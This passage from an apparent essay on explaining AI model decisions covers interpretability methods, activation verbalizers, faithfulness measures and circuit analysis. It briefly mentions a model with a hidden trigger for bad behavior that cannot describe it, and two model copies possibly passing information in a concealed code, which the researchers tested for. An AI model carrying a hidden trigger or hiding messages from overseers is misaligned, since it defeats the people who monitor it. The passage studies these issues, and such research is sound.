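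The table lists the errors that the two accounts predict, whether or not anyone has observed them. Current models make few mistakes on sums this small, so a tester would need harder sums, and the network may use other paths for those.

The schoolbook account is therefore good enough for a user who wants to check that 95 is right, because it justifies the answer and would do so even if the model had guessed. It is a poor guide for someone deciding which of the model's sums to double-check, because it would lead them to pick the sums with a carry.

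In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose steps also match the model's internal steps, and they want the second kind. The schoolbook account is at best the first kind, because the researchers found the same two paths when they examined the conversation in which Claude said it had carried the 1.

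A better explanation is that the model estimated the size of the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. This is also incomplete, but it includes no false step. It is just as easy to understand, and a false explanation can't be justified when a true one is equally simple.

Addition is an easy case because ordinary words can describe the unfamiliar method. It is harder to explain a method whose steps involve concepts that people don't have.

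### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define these cases with two sets. C_M contains the concepts a model uses, and C_H contains the concepts a person understands. Explanation is straightforward where the sets overlap, as they presumably do for "Texas". The person lacks the remaining machine concepts, written C_M ∖ C_H, but people can learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those that affect what the model computes but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

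One conjecture is that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behavior. In its strong version, called the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behavior of such a system. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems in the right "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. The idea is modeled on computers, any of which can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above a certain level can likewise understand each other, given enough time, notes and good teaching.

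Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true. They point out that research into how models work internally depends on at least the weak version, which is a reason to hope that version is true but not evidence that it is.

Evidence will be hard to collect because researchers who look for patterns they can name will mostly find that kind. The many prompts on which Anthropic's researchers got no satisfying insight may have involved alien concepts, or the tools may have been too crude. The conjecture also concerns what people could understand given enough time, but a doctor with a patient waiting has only a few minutes. A concept that a research team could translate in a year is, in practice, alien to her.

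Researchers can sometimes show that a pattern matters before they know what it means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. Finally, transplanting the pattern from one input to another must make the model treat the second input as if it had the property. Researchers can test versions of the last two conditions on a pattern they have not named.

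Suppose the hospital's model is a neural network, and a certain pattern in its activations appears for about one patient in thirty. Removing the pattern lowers these patients' scores, and copying it into the activations for other patients raises theirs. The doctors read the records but can't say what the patients with the pattern have in common. The pattern is a difference-maker, so a correct explanation of some flags has to mention it even though nobody knows what to call it.

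### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving such patterns new names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people and models divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a network unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the concept *sentiment* with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

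They also discuss how precise a new word should be. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and a word as general as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a full description of a network's arithmetic is too specific, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is too general.

In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only the numbers for the new words. Two of the words stood for human ideas about how long or how varied responses should be, and using them in a prompt changed the responses accordingly. Another stood for the model's own standard of a good response. Using that word in prompts produces examples of what the model rates highly, which people can study.

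Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, though they concede that a long enough description in ordinary language may exist for any concept. They compare relying on such descriptions to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention one, and they add that words can be combined, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument for giving new words to developers and auditors, who will meet the same concept many times. New words don't help a patient who asks one question about one flag, since she would need the long description anyway.

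Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once models surpass people, since people don't know how to do what only the machine can do. Their view contradicts another objection, that models will come to share our concepts as they improve.

They accept that people can name a concept without understanding it. To explain understanding, they borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who said that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability but within reach with a teacher's help. A new word is worth teaching only if its meaning is within that range for the people who will use it.

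### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine. Researchers had already found counterparts of familiar ideas, such as king safety, inside chess programs. In a 2023 study that Hewitt and colleagues describe, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, for teachable concepts that were new to human players. They developed a separate procedure for teaching these concepts and taught four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded.

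The result shows that a concept can lie outside everything people know and still be learnable. We can infer little from it about how many concepts are alien, because the researchers looked for teachable ones. The concepts were also only slightly beyond what the pupils already knew, which would be true of few other people. A casual player shown the same material might learn nothing. Similarly, a specialist in blood clots might make sense of a pattern that a junior doctor could not.

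Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether a lesson has worked, since a player who has grasped a concept should find better moves in new positions. Hewitt and colleagues mention a contrasting case from the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. If a general idea lay behind that move, people have yet to understand it.

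### From activations to sentences

Teaching takes months and works for a handful of concepts. A faster approach is to train a model to translate activations directly into sentences, a method known as activation verbalization. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both copied from the one under study, and works as follows:

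1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word or part of a word.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation of its own.
4. The training procedure measures the distance between the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that led to a close match.

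The researchers report the quality of the match as the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A fresh copy of a model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, so the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses. This initial training brought the share recovered to about 0.3 or 0.4.

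The method can suggest explanations that no one would have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before that word. So the team suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

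### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove the text true

The training procedure never checks whether a sentence is true or even makes sense. In some early runs without the head start, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the share recovered went up, evidently because the reconstructor had learned to decode the gibberish.

The two copies could in principle share a less obvious code, hidden in the wording of ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The share recovered fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the sentences mean.

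A sentence can carry information through its meaning and still be false. According to one description, a passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle. The passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. A reconstructor given this name will still produce an activation suited to a text about Korean history, so the false detail helps with reconstruction.

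The descriptions an autoencoder starts with also matter. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, cite a July 2026 experiment in which autoencoders with different starting descriptions reached similar reconstruction scores but made claims that were far from equally believable. The experimenters used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained one autoencoder on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, against 0.70 for an autoencoder trained on normal descriptions. A model acting as judge gave its claims an average truth score of 0.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one, whose score had fallen from 21 percent during training.

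Training removed material that carried no information. When the experimenters ended every starting description with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first eighth of training. False claims about the passage survived, perhaps because they still gave clues to its topic. The false descriptions also tended to quote the passage's last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

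Lek and colleagues identify a further problem, which is that a true and informative statement may earn no reward. Researchers scale the activations to length 1. For a given description, let μ be the average of all the activations that fit it. The smallest average squared error that any single guess of length 1 can achieve is then

2 − 2‖μ‖

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. These directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the smallest possible error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also cancel out. The error stays at 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by providing the description.

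### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A better test of a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Anthropic had already found that Claude plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude writes a second line ending in "rabbit", and that word is present in its activations before it starts the second line. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times.

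The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They took the difference between the two, scaled it up, and added it to the model's own activation at the line break. With a large enough change, "rabbit" no longer ended the poem, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

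The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team instead replaced the model's activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme at all. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they could use the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. The team suggests that in the newer model the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several words, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

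The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment reduces this concern. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation, which increased the share of odd answers by more than a random change did. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

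These experiments are good evidence that the descriptions pick up something the model uses, but they support only one theme in each description and leave the rest untested. The description about the rabbit also quoted a request to fix a poem and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

### Invented details

Such claims are confabulations, and they are common. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 against the texts the model had read, roughly 64 percent of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about finer details. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighboring words, since recurring claims were true more often.

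Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The effect shows up only in averages and is too noisy to serve as an automatic check on a single claim.

All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can read without an autoencoder. Users mostly want to know about the model's internal state, but the researchers have nothing to compare claims about that state with. Those claims may be no more accurate than the claims about the text. However, a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, nothing in the English prompt said that the user was Russian, but the model seems to have represented the user that way.

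Lek and colleagues studied the problem in September 2026 with the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his full name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell, and his last name as Scott Gellell.

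The descriptions were still useful. Another model, given only the descriptions, could answer questions about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and other features with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. A reader of the Jonn Hart description would correctly learn that the passage gives somebody's real name, and would be badly misled only if they believed one of the names.

When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, both usefulness and confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's team had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in its own models. The studies used different models and judges, so each result could be right for its own case, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable in either study.

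Lek and colleagues propose a different reward as a partial remedy. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to an activation and rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points east, and the noisy version lies about midway between north and east. "East or west" now rules out north and settles the matter, so the statement that earned nothing before earns a reward. The descriptions remained about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims:

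| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard method | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

This is a real improvement, but most of the claims are still unsupported.

### Asking questions about an activation

Other verbalizers answer a question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. This is convenient, but the question can prompt the verbalizer to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers of this kind and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One verbalizer produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks.

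Errors are also hard to trace. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on March 9, 2002. If a verbalizer names the wrong host, nobody can tell whether it failed to read the name from the activation or made a mistake in answering the question.

Zhao and colleagues separate the two steps. One model tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. Anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original. The researchers also reward the first model for getting names and numbers right, which an autoencoder's training doesn't do directly. Their method beat the best earlier one by up to 17 percentage points on questions about the gist of a text and 9 points on details. On clinical summaries,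 it produced made-up patient names far less often.

The best versions scored only about 0.64 out of 1, and roughly a third of their reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is also designed only to recover what an activation retains of the text. A doctor could learn from it that the network had encoded her patient's recent surgery, but not whether the surgery affected the patient's score.

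### When a translation is good enough

A fluent translation of an activation is no evidence that the concept in it was translatable, because a verbalizer writes fluent English about any activation it receives. Given a concept with no human equivalent, it would probably use the nearest human ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model may hold some information in a form it can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

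Before offering a translation as an explanation, the explainer should show that the pattern affected the output. The translation should then predict what the model does in new cases, especially those where the next most likely translation predicts something different. Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book fits both sentences equally well, so it gets no credit for distinguishing them.

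Suppose a specialist suggests that the hospital's unnamed pattern means "recently bedridden". The analysts could collect records of bedridden patients without the pattern and of active patients with it. If there are few of either, the doctor can use the term as long as she knows where it fails. The explanation might read, "The model treats her much like a patient who has recently been bedridden, though it also does this for some patients on long flights." If there are many exceptions and they have nothing in common, "bedridden" is the wrong word, and the doctor would be better off without it because it would lead her to check the wrong thing.

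How accurate the translation must be depends on what people will do with it. A developer looking for faults can work with a description that is mostly wrong, as with the Russian answers, because the next step is to search the training data. A patient or borrower can't do that search and will simply believe the explanation.

When no translation passes, the hospital could still tell the doctor that the flag depended partly on a pattern nobody has been able to interpret. It could show her other patients with the same pattern and report how often such patients turned out to have clots. It could also give the counterfactual about the patient's oxygen reading, which remains true however strange the mechanism is.

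If a lender's neural network combines credit utilization and late payments in a way nobody can describe, the lender can still name both in its refusal notice, because US law doesn't require it to say how they affected the decision. But if the main reason is a pattern spread across hundreds of card transactions, with no factor that matters much by itself, the lender may have no accurate reason to put in the notice. It should then refuse the loan on grounds it can state, or use a different model.

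## Test the explanation against the model

Testing an explanation means changing the input or the model's internal state, running the model again, and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts. Deciding what the explanation predicts is usually harder than running the model. For example, "low blood oxygen" might mean that the patient would have scored lower without it, or that it was enough by itself for a high score, and either claim can be true while the other is false.

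### Three measures and the claims they test

Let s(x) be the model's score for an input x, such as a patient's record. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests a feature attribution:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers, I is a change to the input, and x − I is the input after the change. φ·I multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, giving the drop in score that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity therefore treats the attributions as predictions of how the score will change, and zero is a perfect result.

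DeYoung and colleagues proposed two other measures in 2020 for explanations that name a set of features, R, without giving them numbers:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency tests the claim that the named features support the output by themselves. Confusingly, a low number is good, because it means the score dropped little when the other features were removed. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the output depends on the named features. It measures how much the score drops when those features are removed, so a high number is good.

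We can try all three on the simplified hospital model. The patient's score of 0.70 is the sum of a starting 0.15, 0.25 for low oxygen, 0.15 for the ward code, and 0.15 for her fast pulse and fast breathing, either of which would be enough to add the full 0.15. Suppose an explanation again names oxygen and the ward. If we keep only those two, the score drops by 0.15 to 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.15. If we remove them, the score drops by 0.40 to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.40.

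For infidelity, we also have to choose which changes to test, and that choice can determine which explanation scores better. The Shapley values are 0.25 for oxygen, 0.15 for the ward, and 0.075 each for pulse and breathing. If we remove one of the four features at a time, removing pulse or breathing changes nothing, so the Shapley values are wrong by 0.075 in two of the four tests, and their infidelity is about 0.003. An attribution that gives pulse and breathing zero and keeps the other two values has an infidelity of zero. But if we remove pulse and breathing together, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 0.15, while the other attribution predicts no drop.

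### Cases where the measures disagree

Suppose a model uses only two features, low oxygen and a fast pulse, and a patient with both scores 0.9. The explanation names only low oxygen. In one version of the model, either feature is enough for a score of 0.9, while in the other the patient must have both features to score that high.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both features | 0.9 | 0.9 |
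| Score with only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency of "low oxygen" | 0, perfect | 0.8, as bad as possible |
| Comprehensiveness of "low oxygen" | 0, as bad as possible | 0.8, perfect |

If the analyst removes only one feature at a time, infidelity has the same flaw as ranking a refused applicant's problems by correcting each one alone. The attribution with the lowest infidelity gives both features zero when either is enough, and gives each 0.8 when both are needed.

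An explanation that names both features gets perfect marks for sufficiency and comprehensiveness in both versions. Yet the doctor needs to know which version she has, because if the oxygen reading turns out to be faulty, the high score should stand only in the version where either feature is enough. Neither measure can detect that the explanation leaves out how the features combine, because both test only a set of features. The explanation has to include a word such as "either" or "together", and somebody has to test that word too.

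Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which each measure ranks a different explanation highest. A model with four features gives an input a score of 20, and three attributions explain that score differently. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest numbers in each attribution count as the named ones.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
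|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing one feature at a time, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the model isn't especially strange. An organization that chose its measure after seeing these results could present any of the three explanations as the most faithful.

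### A general scheme for the measures

To show where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues divide each one into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the analyst will try. The assessment rule determines how well the model's response to each comparison fits the explanation. The aggregation rule combines these assessments into one number. In their notation, where e is the explanation,

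faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation rule. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, reversing the sign where necessary so that higher is always better. Each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six of them are:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
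|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Apply changes from a chosen distribution | Squared error of the predicted drop, made negative | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all the same size | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The drop in score | Mean of one result |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb more and more of the top-ranked features | The drop in score | Mean |
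| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | The drop in score, made negative | Mean of one result |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturb features outside the top-ranked ones | Size of the change, made negative | Mean |

Even measures that look alike can rest on different assumptions about what an explanation means. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves its faithfulness correlation unchanged but usually changes its infidelity. This is because the correlation depends only on whether larger numbers go with larger drops in the model's output, while infidelity depends on whether the numbers are the right size.

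Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures disagree because nobody had fully specified what the explanation was meant to claim. A list of features can't be judged accurate until it is tied to a definite claim. It could mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could be meant to predict changes in the score, rank the features, or only identify the top few. On this view, it is a mistake to search for one true measure of faithfulness. The analyst should work out what the explanation means in its setting from its form, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. These may not settle everything, and for the loan refusal they left open how to rank factors that matter only together.

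### Are some measures simply bad?

A skeptic could reply that some measures disagree because they are faulty. The main complaint is that removing features creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. If an analyst removes a patient's oxygen reading by setting it to zero, the model receives a record that no living patient could have. The resulting score may reflect how the model handles impossible inputs more than how important the oxygen reading is.

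A vendor could also exploit this by training its model to give a very low score to any record with a blank field. Scores for complete records would stay the same, but the comprehensiveness of almost any explanation would rise, because removing any feature would cause a large drop in the score. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research showing that people can inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

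So the skeptic is right that a measure can be bad, but bad measures can't account for all the disagreement. In the two-feature example, we know every score exactly, and a patient with low oxygen and a normal pulse is ordinary. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still lead to opposite conclusions because they test different claims, so a better measure would not make them agree.

To find out which problem they have, analysts can keep the claim the same and change how they test it. Suppose the claim is that the patient's score would have been lower with a normal oxygen reading. One analyst replaces the patient's reading with 97 percent, and another replaces it with readings from similar patients who were breathing normally. If their results differ widely, at least one of them chose a poor substitute, or the word "normal" is too vague. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement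 value can be part of the claim in one setting and part of the measurement in another.

Their argument is also limited because they deliberately chose measures that use only the model's scores, so it is no surprise that the measures share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the computation inside the model would reject that standard and want to test the explanation against that computation too.

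### What changing an activation shows

Researchers test claims about a network's internal mechanism by patching, which means copying part of an activation from one input to another, as in the experiment with Texas and California. They can also knock a part out by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If the output changes, the part affects the output in that setting rather than merely correlating with it.

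*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies both methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, in this case Mary. Munigety measures how much higher the model scores that name than the other, and then copies activations between prompts that differ only in their names.

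An attention head in the tenth of the model's twelve layers had a recovery score of +1.02 by itself. Attention heads are small components that move information from one word to another, and this one evidently carries the right name to the end of the sentence. The score was still +0.96 after Munigety reworded the prompts.

Munigety also found fifteen activation patterns that each responded strongly to a particular name. Knocking out one of them weakened the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73, so the patterns do have an effect. But when Munigety knocked out all fifteen together, the model still preferred the right name on 98 percent of prompts. The explanation "the model relies on these patterns" would have passed the first test and failed the second. The most selective patterns also tended to affect the output less than the others,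 so a pattern's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

Barez and colleagues give formulas for such tests. For a group of components S,

necessity = 1 − (performance with S knocked out ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything except S knocked out ÷ normal performance

High numbers are good for both necessity and sufficiency here, unlike sufficiency for input features. They recommend comparing the results with those for random groups of the same size, since knocking out enough of any network will damage it. They also recommend checking that the intervention affects the behavior in question more than other behaviors. Strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve together because networks often have redundant pathways. If two pathways can each produce the behavior alone, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, just as either symptom was enough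 in the two-feature model.

Testing neurons inside the network also requires choosing a comparison case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A claim that a neuron "matters" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also states what replaced the neuron's value.

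### Matching a causal model to a network

A more ambitious explanation is that the network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm is a simple causal model, with an input, some intermediate variables and an output. It counts as an abstraction of the network only if it gives the same answers and changing an intermediate variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

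One test task presents two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the results.

1. Give the algorithm A, A on the left and B, C on the right. The left pair matches and the right one doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Take a second input with D, E on the left. Its left pair doesn't match.
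3. Put that result into the first run in place of "the left pair matches". Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm answers "yes".
4. Find the part of the network that supposedly represents whether the left pair matches. Copy its activation from the second input into the first run, and see whether the network also switches to "yes".

Researchers repeat this with many inputs. The share of cases where the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

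A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to find it. The map translates the activation into a new list of numbers, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own numbers. Most researchers allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In these experiments, linear maps do little more than rotate the activation.

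Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test becomes empty. If the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for the task matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
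- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and return an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The match then comes from the map, and we learn nothing about how the network solves the task.

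The researchers showed that this can happen in practice. With a complicated map, they reached over 80 percent accuracy on the task with pairs, using a small network whose parameters were still random. On the task with names, they reached 100 percent with untrained language models. They did better with some untrained models than with fully trained models of the same size.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues think this may favor linear maps but admit they cannot make the intuition precise. They advise using a linear map when there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing on new material also helps. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

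Restricting the map doesn't remove the danger entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

### Why incompatible accounts can pass

Even with strict rules, a network can match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network so small that they could list the candidate explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

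There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task without the rest. They found 85 that did it perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. This gave about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with just two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

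The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it has one more neuron.

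These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in real language models, though perhaps not in every case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with identical functions in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

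*Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its circuits were not interchangeable, even though researchers could defend each of the choices that led to them. Multiple circuits may not be worrying if they have the same function. The paper also cites Joseph Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

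Researchers also cannot show that an explanation of one network is correct by pointing to another network that behaves the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units carrying this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

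Whether it matters that several accounts fit the same model depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. The doctor can accept this, because every account that reproduces the hospital's model must give the same result for a different oxygen reading. A developer who wants to remove one step of the computation needs more, since the accounts may differ on whether that step exists and which neurons perform it. Anyone who says "the model first checks this and then that" should therefore say whether they looked for other accounts and how many they found.

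### Choosing among accounts that pass

Scientists face a similar problem when two theories fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing between accounts of a model by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They begin with a real dispute, in which two research teams gave inconsistent explanations of the same model on the same task. They take the virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science:

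| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the existing observations probable |
| Precision | Rules out many results that could have occurred |
| Unification | Connects separate observations instead of predicting them one by one |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | Uses few parts, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts new observations that nobody used to build it |
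| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone adds exceptions to save it |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They hold that an explanation must be falsifiable and describe a step-by-step causal mechanism. Simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most for choosing between explanations that meet both conditions.

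They make "hard to vary" precise with a score:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

Here k(E) is the complexity of explanation E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. Suppose we measure both terms in bits. If a researcher adds an exception that takes 20 bits to state and improves the fit by 5 bits, the score falls by 15. If the exception improves the fit by 30 bits, the score rises by 10, so the original explanation was missing something.

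Fruitfulness seems the most useful virtue here, because it can expose a match that depends on the training examples, as the new names did for Sutter and colleagues. But it can't distinguish between accounts that make the same predictions for every test anyone can run. Simplicity can be ambiguous, since the account with the fewest parts may not have the shortest description. The virtues give researchers reasons to prefer one account, but there is no formula for weighing them against each other.

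Agreement between methods is another source of evidence. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets two criteria. First, a single method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Second, among methods that meet this condition, those with the same goal should give explanations that agree when the case is the same, but not when the cases are different.

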